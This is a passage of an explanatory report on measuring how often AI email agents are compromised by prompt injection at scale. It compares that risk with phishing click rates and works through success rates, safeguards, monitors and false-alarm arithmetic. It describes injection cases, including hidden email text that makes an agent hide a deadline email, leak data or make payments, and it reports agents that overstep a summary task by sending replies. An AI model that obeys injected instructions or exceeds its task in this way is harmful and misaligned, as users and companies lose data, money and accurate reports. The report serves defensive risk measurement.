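# Measuring the risk that AI agents are compromised by untrusted input at high volume

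## What does it mean for a message to compromise an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as email, a browser or a command line, to carry out tasks for a user. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces more text by predicting what comes next. To make the model an agent, software runs it in a loop. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this software as acting on the model's output, for example by running a search or opening a file, and feeding the result back to the model as input. An agent asked to find out when the plumber is coming might search the inbox, open two emails, check the calendar and then answer.

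Much of the content in that loop comes from strangers. Untrusted input is any content an agent reads that neither its user nor its operator (whoever set the agent up) wrote. Incoming email is the clearest example, since anyone who knows the address can send the agent text, but web pages, shared documents and product reviews also count. A prompt injection is text placed in untrusted input to make an agent follow an outsider's instructions, and a hostile message is untrusted input that contains a prompt injection. An agent is compromised when it takes an action that the attacker wanted and the user did not authorise.

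### Why a model can take an email for an instruction

Older software has a related weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fix this by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so the database cannot run the contents. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why that fix does not work for LLMs. An LLM receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the text of the email as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), with no separate place for commands, and predicts the next token from all of them together.

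NIST likens this flaw to the one behind SQL injection. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. He prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. He thinks developers may never eliminate the risk, but they can reduce it and limit the damage.

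Developers typically tag an agent's input to mark which text came from the user, which came from a tool, and which is the model's own earlier reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate which source the model attributes each piece of text to. They trained the probes on identical text wrapped in each of the tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

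They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "own reasoning" under the correct tags, 83% with the tags removed, and 85% with everything tagged as the user's words. The score depended on how the text sounded and hardly at all on the tags. This seems to carry over to attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the probes measured the least confusion about the source to 70% when they measured the most.

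An agent forbidden to act on anything it finds in an email could not handle the many ordinary requests that people want handled. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. It is fine for the email to contain a request, but the agent should act on it only if the approval is real. An agent that disregards all such claims will also disregard the true ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that any fixed rule must either block some legitimate requests or let some false ones through. Their argument is informal and relies on the agent having no way to check the claim. An agent that can look up the approval in the company's own records is better able to tell whether it is real.

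The word "authorise" in the definition of compromise also needs care, because an agent may exceed its user's request even without a false claim of permission. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, with a user who wanted only a summary of some legal correspondence. The model sent a reply in 54.0% of cases when the emails falsely claimed that the assistant had standing permission to do so, and in 49.8% when they merely mentioned that an automatic reply would be fine. A tester who attributed the whole 54.0% to the false claim would mostly be counting cases in which the agent would have overstepped its task anyway.

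### Jailbreaking

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break the rules its developer set for it. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection the user is the victim, and the attacker is somebody who may never have touched the system. Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that he kept seeing people use the first term for the second thing. NIST draws the line by what the attacker controls: a jailbreak is a kind of direct prompting attack, made by the system's primary user, while "indirect prompt injection" requires control over some outside resource that the model will take in. (NIST also uses "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the user, which hasn't helped.)

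A model's score against jailbreaks can't substitute for its score against hostile email, because the attackers get different feedback. A jailbreaker reads each reply and can adjust the next request, while the sender of a hostile email often learns at most whether the attack worked.

### One message, step by step

For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. One of the competition's test situations is a mild example of a compromise.

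1. A marketing email arrives in an employee's inbox. Its sender has planted text in the body that is meant for the assistant. The text asks it to mark a different email, about a contract deadline, as read and to leave that email out of its summary.
2. The employee asks the agent to check for urgent mail, a routine task. The agent calls its mail tool, which returns the new messages, the marketing email among them.
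3. The model treats the planted text as part of its job.
4. The agent calls the tool that marks the deadline email as read, then writes a pleasant summary without it. The employee misses the deadline.

The attack can fail in several ways. The agent may never read the message, because the user asked about something else and the search returned other mail. It may read the message but ignore the planted text and give the user an accurate summary. It may also follow the planted text but have the resulting action blocked by safeguards. The agent completes the action only if none of these happens.

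Safeguards are defences outside the model, and they can act at more than one point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two layers. Probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. A separate classifier blocks dangerous tool calls that the model makes. A probe can therefore stop a hostile message that the model would have ignored anyway, which makes it harder to tell what the safeguards achieved.

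A competition with a simulated email assistant shows how much the choice of stage matters. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) invited participants to write emails that would make the assistant send a specified text to a specified address. The first phase, which ended in February 2025, drew about 371,000 submissions. The organisers recorded whether the model called the email tool even when a defence had flagged the message, so the submissions can be sorted by the stage each one reached. The shares below are calculated from their rounded counts.

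| Where the email ended | Emails | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Not read: the assistant did not retrieve it | about 9,000 | 2.4% |
| Read, but the model did not call the email tool | about 321,000 | 86.5% |
| Followed, but a defence had flagged the email | about 34,000 | 9.2% |
| Followed and not flagged, but with the wrong address or text | about 4,200 | 1.1% |
| Completed as the attacker wanted | about 3,000 | 0.8% |

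The measured success rate depends heavily on what counts as a compromise. Counting every call to the email tool, as someone interested only in the model would, gives 11%. Counting only the calls that no defence had flagged gives 1.9%, and requiring the right address and text gives 0.8%. The models were Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, both long out of date, so the differences between these rates are useful but none of the rates describes a current agent.

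Counting the emails that safeguards flag can make the safeguards look more effective than they are. The defences flagged about 183,000 emails, but in roughly 149,000 of those cases the model had not called the tool.

Nor are the stages independent. The model called the tool for 19% of the flagged emails and for only 4% of the unflagged ones, which Abdelnabi and colleagues read as a trade-off: an email bland enough to get past the defences is less likely to move the model. Anyone who measured the two stages separately and multiplied the results would expect more than 5% of submissions to get past both, when the true figure was 1.9%. (The counts pool two models and several defences, so part of that gap may come from the mixture.)

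Even "completed" can be ambiguous. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which the user mentions private details, such as a passport number, then asks the agent to summarise the latest email. The attack succeeds if the agent sends those details to the attacker, and fails if it just writes the summary. An agent that sends the details to a mistyped address fits neither description.

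Counting partial successes of that kind can change the measured success rate considerably. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, scored the same runs of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on simulated banking tasks in two ways. The attacks succeeded 48% of the time if any harmful action carrying the attacker's details counted, and 34% if the agent had to achieve the attacker's goal in full. A transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line passes the first test and fails the second, even though the attacker gets the money. For an attack to succeed in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened. If an agent marked the deadline email as read and then told the employee so, the attack would have counted as a failure there, but it is a compromise by the definition above.

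### Attempts, scenarios and success rates

An attempt is one run in which an agent reads one hostile message, so unread messages aren't counted. Some tests avoid unread messages by design. For its browser test, Anthropic selected environments in which the agent always sees the attack. This is reasonable for studying a model, but the resulting rate applies only to messages the agent reads.

A scenario is one test situation: a user task, a set of tools, a place for the injection and an attacker's goal. The deadline email is one scenario, and a tester can make hundreds of attempts at it, either varying the wording or repeating it. The same wording can produce different outcomes because models choose their words partly at random. Jia and colleagues replayed test episodes up to the moment the agent first read the injection, then let each one finish several times. With Qwen3-8B's reasoning switched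 off, the outcome differed between repeats in 7% of cases. With reasoning on, it differed in 28%. For some reasoning agents, a single run and a rerun gave different verdicts as much as 35% of the time. So a given message may have some probability of compromising a given agent, rather than always succeeding or always failing.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that end in compromise. It is hard to interpret without knowing which attempts were counted. Participants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues made 271,588 attempts and, after looking at the agents' responses, submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The judges accepted 8,648, which is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts. The organisers report their results as a share of all attempts.

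Testers also report the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts succeeds, written ASR@k for k attempts. This can be much higher than the share of individual attempts that succeed. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios against Claude Opus 5, with the model's reasoning on and the safeguards off. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, about 45 out of 8,000. Those successes were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios, so the ASR@200 was 32.5%.

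### A company with 1,000 agents

Every message in tests like these is hostile, but nearly all the mail in a working inbox is ordinary. Estimating the hostile share requires field data. Suppose a company runs 1,000 email agents, one for each employee, and each agent reads 100 incoming messages a day, for a total of 100,000. At that volume, even tiny probabilities matter. If one message in a million led to a compromise, averaged over all the mail, the company could expect a compromise about every ten days.

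The company probably already has a similar number for its human staff, the share who click on a test phishing email. Three measures could replace it for agents. The first is the chance that a single message compromises the agent that reads it. The second is campaign exposure, the number of the 1,000 agents that one attacker's campaign is likely to compromise before somebody stops it. The third is the attacker budget, the attempts, money, time and access an attacker needs to find a message that works.

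## What do phishing click rates measure, and what changes when an agent reads the mail?

In a simulated phishing exercise, a company sends fake phishing emails to its own staff and records what they do. An email might claim that a password is about to expire and give a link to renew it. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page explaining that the email was a test, often with some training. The click rate is the number of people who clicked divided by the number who received the email.

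That denominator includes people who never opened the email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 test emails that a large research university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails. In the campaigns that tracked opening, they opened only 35%, so perhaps one in three people who opened an email clicked. This estimate is rough because only some campaigns tracked opening, and the usual tracking method, an invisible image that loads with the email, misses people whose mail program blocks images. An agent's ASR leaves out unread messages, so the comparable university figure is nearer one in three than 12.5%.

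The numerator differs too, because a click rate counts people who clicked but went no further along with those who were compromised. *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) describes an exercise at NIST in which 8.7% of recipients clicked on a link about a faulty security token. Only a quarter of those who clicked then typed anything into the login page, which is 2.1% of all recipients.

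### What the field studies found

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large logistics, finance and transport company for 15 months. The company sent each of them eight test phishing emails. The employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, but 32.1% of them clicked at least once. Warnings were much of the reason the average was low. Two thirds of the employees saw a banner above each test email saying that it looked suspicious, and they clicked on 3% to 4% of the emails. The other third saw no banner and clicked on about 10%.

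*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre with 19,789 employees. Each employee received one test email a month for eight months in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training, which appeared when they clicked, or to a control group that saw only an error page. The trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which may explain why the effect was so small. By the end of the trial, 56% of staff had clicked at least once.

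Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm, who each received one test email. They found that training had no significant effect on clicks or reports.

| Study | Staff | Test emails per person | Emails clicked | Staff who clicked at least once | Emails reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 | 8 | 5.7% | 32% | 9.4% |
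| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 | 11 (median) | 12.5% | not given | 5.6% |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | 1 | 10.4% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | up to 8 | 12.7% | 56% | not given |

The 12.7% for San Diego is an average over all the emails, calculated from the number of people who received each one. Some clicks recorded in studies like these come from mail security software, which follows links to check where they lead. A badly configured exercise counts those visits as failures. Ho and colleagues had to discard clicks from Microsoft's network for this reason.

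### The click rate depends on the email

Click rates varied widely across the San Diego test emails. One about an Outlook password was clicked by 1.8% of its recipients, and one about a vacation policy change by 30.8%. That gap is about 17 times the effect of the training. If a company sends a phishing test that is hard to spot in spring and one that is easy to spot in autumn, its click rate will fall even if its staff have learned nothing.

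Steves and colleagues proposed the Phish Scale so that companies could take into account how hard a phishing email is to spot when they interpret its click rate. A rater counts the cues that could reveal the email as phishing, such as spelling mistakes, an odd sender address or a generic greeting. The rater also judges how well the email's premise fits the recipients' work. An email with few cues and a good fit is rated "very difficult".

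Steves and colleagues rated three of seven NIST phishing exercises as very difficult, and these had click rates of 20.5%, 43.8% and 49.3%. The other four had click rates between 8.7% and 11.6%. The most successful email seemed to come from the personal Gmail account of NIST's director and asked managers to tell their groups about a new safety requirement. The ratings match the click rates well, but a good match was almost certain because Steves and colleagues had seen these click rates when they chose the boundaries between few, some and many cues. Rozema and Davis tested the scale more fairly on a company's emails. Staff clicked on 7.0% of the easy ones, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. They warn that a company with a target click rate of about 2% can reach it by sending easy emails.

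Attackers can now cheaply produce phishing emails that are hard to spot. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested phishing emails on 101 participants. Recipients clicked on 54% of the fully automated emails, which an AI tool had personalised using what it found about them online. The rate was the same for emails written by human experts, but only 12% for ordinary scam emails. The sample is too small to give precise rates, but the gap between 54% and 12% is unlikely to be due to chance.

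The Phish Scale rates how hard a phishing email is for people to detect (NIST, 2023), so it may not work for agents. An agent may spot a misspelled domain every time and still obey hidden text that no human recipient would see.

### Reports and the race against the first click

Many mail programs have a button for reporting a suspicious email to the security team. The report rate, the share of recipients who press it, was between 5% and 10% in the studies above. The same recipient can click the phishing link and report the email, so the click rate and report rate can rise together.

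The speed of reporting matters at least as much as the rate. In the study by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. For a company of 1,000 employees in which a campaign targets 100, they expect 8 to 25 reports, including one in the first five minutes "with high probability". The five-minute estimate seems optimistic at the low end, since 10% of eight reports is less than one. But a report within half an hour looks very likely, and one report can be enough for the security team to delete the email from everyone else's inbox.

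Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click for 9 of the 17 emails that got both. For those 9, the report typically came about 30 minutes earlier, which they think is too short for a response that relies on people.

### How many emails does it take to get one click?

Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2013) estimated the risk to people from a whole phishing campaign, using data from a firm that runs phishing exercises. An attacker who sends three emails has a better than 50% chance of getting at least one click. Six emails raise the chance to 80%, and ten make a click almost certain.

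If each recipient clicks with probability p, regardless of what the others do, the chance of at least one click from n emails is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Verizon doesn't print the formula, but it gets its figure for six emails by running the three-email campaign twice, which only works if the two runs are independent. An 80% chance of at least one click from six emails implies a click rate of about 24% per email. Ten emails would then give a 93% chance. At a click rate of 10%, which is more typical of the recent studies, an attacker would need seven emails to pass 50%.

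The formula assumes that recipients click independently, but a real campaign usually sends everybody the same email. In the San Diego data, the average click rate across the ten test emails, weighted equally, is about 12.6%, which the formula converts to a 74% chance of at least one click from ten recipients. If the attacker instead picks one of the ten emails at random and sends it to all ten recipients, the chance averages 62%. It is 17% with the Outlook password email and 97% with the vacation email.

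So sharing an email makes it less likely that anyone clicks, even though the expected number of clicks is still about 1.3, because the clicks are concentrated in the campaigns that work. An attacker who knows which email is best will send that one rather than pick at random, and gets the 97%.

People who click once are also more likely to click again. Hydari and colleagues found that staff who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, against 9% for those who hadn't. They attribute most of the difference to lasting differences between people. In the study by Lain and colleagues, 32% of employees clicked at least once over eight emails, compared with the 37% expected if clicks were independent and occurred at the average rate. The warning banners account for roughly a third of that gap, since they made some employees much safer than others. Verizon's assumption that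 clicks are independent is therefore wrong for human staff, but not badly wrong.

With 1,000 recipients, the chance of at least one click is no longer informative, because even the weakest San Diego email would get about 18. The strongest would get about 308. A company of that size needs to know how many people will click and how soon somebody will stop the attack.

### Giving agents the same test

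No published study seems to have compared agents with people by sending both the same phishing emails. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares human failure rates of about 9% to 20% with much higher rates for some email agents, but the human figures come from other studies, which used different emails. As the San Diego results show, a different email can change the rate more than tenfold.

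*SusBench* (2025) is the closest comparison between people and agents. It tested 29 people and five agents on websites with dark patterns (designs that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as a box ticked in advance). People and agents avoided them about equally well. This is some evidence that agents are not far more gullible than people, but a ticked box is very different from a request for a password, and the agents tested are now more than a year old.

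A company could still send its old staff phishing tests to its agents, but it might get a click rate of zero and learn very little. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave six email agents a sample of phishing emails from public collections, several of them dating from the 2000s. The agents handled every email safely. Tan and colleagues then had an AI model write new phishing emails and revise its approach based on how each agent responded. These emails had to look realistic and couldn't contain fake system commands, so they relied on ordinary persuasion. One was written as if from a colleague on a software project who needed an access token before a deadline. Two agents failed to recognize most of these emails as phishing and often did what they asked. Two others missed many of them but complied less often. The remaining two, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were affected comparatively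 little.

A demonstration by the security firm Varonis supports the same conclusion. Varonis gave an email agent a mailbox of fake company secrets and tried the tricks that work on employees. According to TechRadar's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*, the agent blocked malicious links but granted access to sensitive data when a request seemed urgent. A plausible request from a colleague is harder to refuse than a link, the classic sign of phishing, unless the agent checks who sent it.

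### Putting an agent in the employee's place

The most immediate change for the company with 1,000 email agents is that the agents read every email. The university staff opened about a third of their test emails. If an agent read all of them and fell for the same share of the emails it read as the staff did, it would fall for nearly three times as many.

There is a good argument that agents ought to avoid many of the mistakes people make with phishing emails. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and Jost, 2024) concludes that phishing is a problem of attention more than knowledge, even among the most susceptible employees. Training helps mainly by reminding people of the threat, since few of them read the material. An agent doesn't skim an email because it is in a hurry or has already read dozens of others.

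Agents still seem to have a version of the attention problem. In *ScamWorld* (2026), agents identified 97% of scam websites when asked directly, but they stopped and reported the site in only 75% of runs while carrying out a task. The two experiments used different instructions, so the agents may not have noticed the same risks in both. But detection rose by 25 percentage points when the user's request included a one-sentence reminder that some websites may be scams, which resembles the effect of the banners on human staff. The company can give an agent that reminder with every message, and the extra sentence costs almost nothing to process. Reading everything increases exposure, but whether it increases compromises depends on how reliably the agent stays suspicious while it works.

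Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. A phishing email that fools the accounts clerk may not fool the engineer at the next desk, because the two have different knowledge and habits. A thousand copies of a model with the same instructions are much more alike, although their inboxes differ and the model's output is partly random. The bunching in the San Diego example therefore becomes more extreme. Most hostile messages might compromise no agents, and a rare one might compromise hundreds. For a given average success rate, any particular message is less likely to do harm, but the worst campaigns do much more damage.

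If a company's agents run on a public model, an attacker can also try any number of messages on that model in private and send only the one that works. To find out whether human staff will fall for an email, the attacker has to send it to them and risk being reported. Private testing raises the risk and makes it much less reassuring that most messages would fail.

Rehearsal also helps the company, and agents are clearly easier to test than people. In the San Diego trial, staff received one test email a month. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues planned a ninth test email, a fake request from the chief executive, but cancelled it after it confused staff. A company can run thousands of tests on a copy of its agent overnight without bothering anyone.

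When agents read the mail, reports of a phishing message may or may not arrive before other agents click. An agent that recognises a hostile message may skip it and continue its task without alerting anyone. Tan and colleagues count ignoring a phishing email as a success, the same as reporting it. That is reasonable when judging one agent, but ignoring the email doesn't warn the other 999. The developer can fix this by having agents report every suspicious message automatically. Agents that did so reliably would far exceed the 5% to 10% reporting rate among people, and would report within seconds.

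But reporting works among people partly because they differ, so someone who recognizes a phishing email can warn others who would have fallen for it. If a message fools nearly every copy of the agent, few copies are left to report it. A report may also come too late. In Verizon's data, only about half of the clicks came within 12 hours of the email, so an early report could still protect many people. Agents that handle mail as it arrives could all have acted within minutes. Agents that read mail only when their users ask would leave the security team more time.

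Finally, one update changes every copy of an agent. Months of training lowered the San Diego staff's failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, while a developer who finds a weakness in an agent can change its instructions or model across the whole company in an afternoon. This is probably the biggest advantage of agents for defenders, but it also means that one mistake reaches every copy. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* tested how an email agent's instructions affect its response to phishing. Under some instructions, which the experimenters had optimised to make agents fail, the failure rate exceeded 97%. A careless edit is unlikely to do that much damage, but after one, the company has no reason to assume that last month's test result still holds.

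## What is the chance that any one message compromises an agent?

The most direct replacement for the click rate is the probability that a single message compromises the agent that receives it. Tests report this probability per hostile message, but an operator's risk depends on the probability per incoming message, which is much lower because nearly all incoming messages are harmless. Confusing the two can make an estimate wrong by a factor of thousands.

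In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks hidden in content that the agents processed succeeded 3.77% of the time against the Sol version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. As TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out, these are shares of attack attempts and not the probability of a breach in real use. Getting from one to the other takes a short formula:

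probability per incoming message = prevalence × P(read) × P(followed) × P(completed)

Prevalence is the share of incoming messages that are hostile. P(read) is the chance that the agent reads a hostile message that has arrived. P(followed) is the chance that the model, having read the message, attempts what the attacker wants. P(completed) is the chance that the attempt gets past the safeguards and achieves the attacker's goal.

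Multiplying the probabilities gives the exact overall probability as long as each one is calculated only from the messages that passed the previous step. For the LLMail-Inject emails, 97.6% × 11.4% × 7.3% gives 0.8%, the same as the direct count.

An attack success rate (ASR) counts only the messages an agent reads. If an agent in real use reads only half of the hostile messages it receives, its operator should halve the published rate to estimate the chance that any one of them compromises it.

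Tests also tend to merge P(followed) and P(completed), although the two can differ widely. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured them separately for two small open models. A monitoring program between the model and its tools allowed only the actions the user's task required. The smaller model attempted the attacker's action in 64% of 156 runs and the larger one in 84%, but the monitor let the action through in only 1.3% and 7.7% of runs. All of the actions it let through came from one of the 13 tasks, in which the agent was allowed to write a status report and the attack made the report false. An operator who saw only the 1.3% would not know how much that low rate depended on the monitor.

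Prevalence and the success rate also have to describe the same messages. Suppose nine in ten of the hostile messages a company receives are crude and never work, while the rest come from experts and work 5% of the time. The success rate across all hostile messages is then 0.5%. An analyst who counted all the hostile messages, but used the 5% success rate from a test with expert attackers, would overestimate the number of compromises tenfold.

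### The expected number of compromises

The company with 1,000 agents receives 100,000 messages a day. Assume that one in 10,000 is hostile and that 0.5% of the hostile ones compromise an agent, counting those that agents never read as failed attacks. Both numbers are invented, but the 0.5% is realistic for a robust model facing skilled attackers. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

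On these assumptions the company receives 10 hostile messages a day and can expect 0.05 compromises a day, or about 18 a year. The probability per incoming message is one in two million. Over 30 days the agents face 300 hostile messages, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

The table shows what happens when the inputs change by a factor of ten.

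| Assumptions | Hostile messages a day | Expected compromises a year | Chance of at least one in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 18 | 78% |
| Prevalence 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 183 | over 99.9% |
| Prevalence 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1.8 | 14% |
| Success rate 5% | 10 | 183 | over 99.9% |
| Success rate 0.05% | 10 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 1,000 messages per agent a day | 100 | 183 | over 99.9% |
| 10 messages per agent a day | 1 | 1.8 | 14% |
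| Prevalence and success rate both ten times higher | 100 | 1,825 | over 99.9% |
| Prevalence and success rate both ten times lower | 1 | 0.18 | 1.5% |

A tenfold error in any input makes the expected number wrong by a factor of ten. If a company doesn't know its prevalence to within a factor of ten, it gains little from measuring its agents' success rate to two decimal places.

As with the San Diego phishing emails, the expected number of successes doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent, but the chance of at least one success does. If each day's ten hostile messages were copies of one email that fooled either every agent or none, the expected number of compromises would still be 18 a year, but the chance of at least one would fall from 78% to 14%.

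### What a compromise costs

Eighteen compromises a year could be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on what the agents are allowed to do. The usual way to include this is to calculate an expected loss:

expected loss per year = sum over kinds of harm of (number per year × cost of each)

Suppose the company's agents can only read, label and summarise mail. The worst an attacker can do is hide or misreport an email, as in the deadline example, and the company estimates that this costs $200 on average. The expected loss is about $3,700 a year.

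Suppose the agents can also send mail and pay invoices, but are compromised at the same rate. If 90% of compromises still cost $200, 9% leak correspondence at a cost of $20,000, and 1% result in a $500,000 payment on a fraudulent invoice, the average compromise costs $6,980. The expected loss is then about $127,000 a year, 35 times as much as before. A test that reported only attack success rates would score both sets of agents as equally safe.

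More than 70% of that larger loss comes from the fraudulent invoices, and the company should expect only one every five or six years. In a year without one, the compromises would cost about $36,000, and the company could easily conclude that this was the normal cost of using agents.

The shares for each kind of harm are the weakest part of the calculation because attackers choose their goals. An attacker who can make an agent hide an email has an obvious reason to try to make it send money instead. Agents may be harder to trick into making a payment, but a company would need to test each goal separately to find out.

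Aljumaily and colleagues score each tool for severity instead of estimating harm in money. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, deleting a file 7, changing a machine's settings 9, and sending out confidential data 10. They then simulated a model that obeys every injected instruction. The strict monitor reduced the share of runs with a successful attack from 100% to 23%, and the average harm from 10 to 0.69. Harm fell about fourteenfold, compared with about fourfold for the success rate, because the remaining attacks could take only low-severity actions.

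Scores like these are useful for ranking defences, but they can't replace costs. A 9 isn't necessarily three times as bad as a 3, so the averages are hard to interpret. The scale also rates the tool and ignores what the agent does with it. The attack that got past the strict monitor made an agent report an abnormal pressure reading as normal. That scores a 3 because it only writes a file, but in an industrial plant it might be the most dangerous outcome on the list.

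### How far to trust an average

The success rate per hostile message has a lot going for it. It allows direct comparisons when different models face the same attacks. Anthropic did this with a fixed set of attacks and found that a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. (Anthropic was comparing its own models with a competitor's. It did warn that one rival, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was at a disadvantage, because the attacks came from a competition in which people had attacked that model.)

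Estimating the rate also takes relatively few attempts. A thousand attempts would typically produce about 5 successes at a rate of 0.5% and about 70 at a rate of 7%, which is enough to tell the two rates apart. Once a company has converted its rates into expected numbers of compromises, it can add the numbers for email, web pages and shared documents to get a total. It can't simply add measures such as the chance of at least one success.

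Comparisons between different tests are much less reliable. The news site VentureBeat noted in June 2026 that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 on one surface, with attacks it already knew, and had reported a robustness score, where higher is better. Anthropic was reporting attack success rates, where lower is better, on several surfaces. Even one developer's results for one model can differ enormously between tests, so a success rate is meaningful only if the test is named. When Claude Mythos 5 ran without safeguards, 0.45% of attack attempts succeeded in Anthropic's coding test and 29.7% succeeded in its browser test. The two tests used different attackers and different tools, so it isn't clear which caused the gap.

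The main objection to the measure is that it averages over attacks, while an attacker chooses one. Aljumaily and colleagues tried six wordings of an injection on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 24 attempts at each. An instruction presented as a requirement of the document's owner succeeded 50% of the time, another wording succeeded 21% of the time, and the other four succeeded 4% of the time or less. The average was 14%, far below the rate for the most successful wording. The researchers had assumed that the wordings ran from weakest to strongest, but the results didn't follow that order, so a tester can't rely on guessing which attack will be the worst.

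The average also depends on how many copies of each attack a test contains. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that a large collection of attacks may mostly repeat a single one. If that attack fails, adding another thousand copies of it will make the agent look safer.

An agent can also average zero compromises in a test and still be vulnerable to a new attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which the attack success rate was 0.00% over 72 scenarios run ten times each. A researcher then designed an attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

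The two results are compatible because they describe different sets of attacks. The company needs to know how often the kind of attack that succeeds will turn up in its mail. If the experts in the earlier example sent all ten of the day's hostile messages instead of one, the success rate would rise from 0.5% to 5% and the expected compromises from 18 a year to 183, with no change to the agents.

Tests can also overestimate the risk. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Most real attackers don't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. The average success rate from such a test may well be too high for ordinary hostile mail, but too low for a determined attacker who has found a message that works.

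One response is to estimate the worst case directly. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* measured the probability that each of many prompts would draw a harmful response from a model, then tracked how the highest probabilities grew as more prompts were added. The growth followed a power law, so the researchers could extend the curve to estimate the risk for many more prompts. They extrapolated from small samples, such as 900 prompts, to much larger ones, such as 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The study tested harmful requests, not prompt injection. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, and an attacker who invents a new kind of attack can break that assumption.

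### A hundred false alarms a day

Detectors that screen incoming messages can lower the chance of a compromise, but they also flag harmless messages. If the company's detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day. The company receives 10 real attacks a day, so even if the detector catches all of them, only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

In general, if π is the prevalence, d the share of hostile messages the detector flags, and f the share of harmless messages it flags, then

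share of alarms that are real = πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f)

When hostile messages are rare, f matters much more than d. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, including two intrusions. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real, and "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". With a rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect detection, 66% are real. If the detector then misses 30% of the intrusions, 58% of alarms are still real.

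People tend to overlook this because they judge a detector by its accuracy and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson assumed his event counts. He also assumed that security staff would stop responding if half of the alarms were false, based on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. The arithmetic holds even if those assumptions are wrong, and for the company with 1,000 agents it gives the following results if the detector catches all ten attacks.

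| Harmless messages flagged | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 5.7% | 5,700 | 0.2% |

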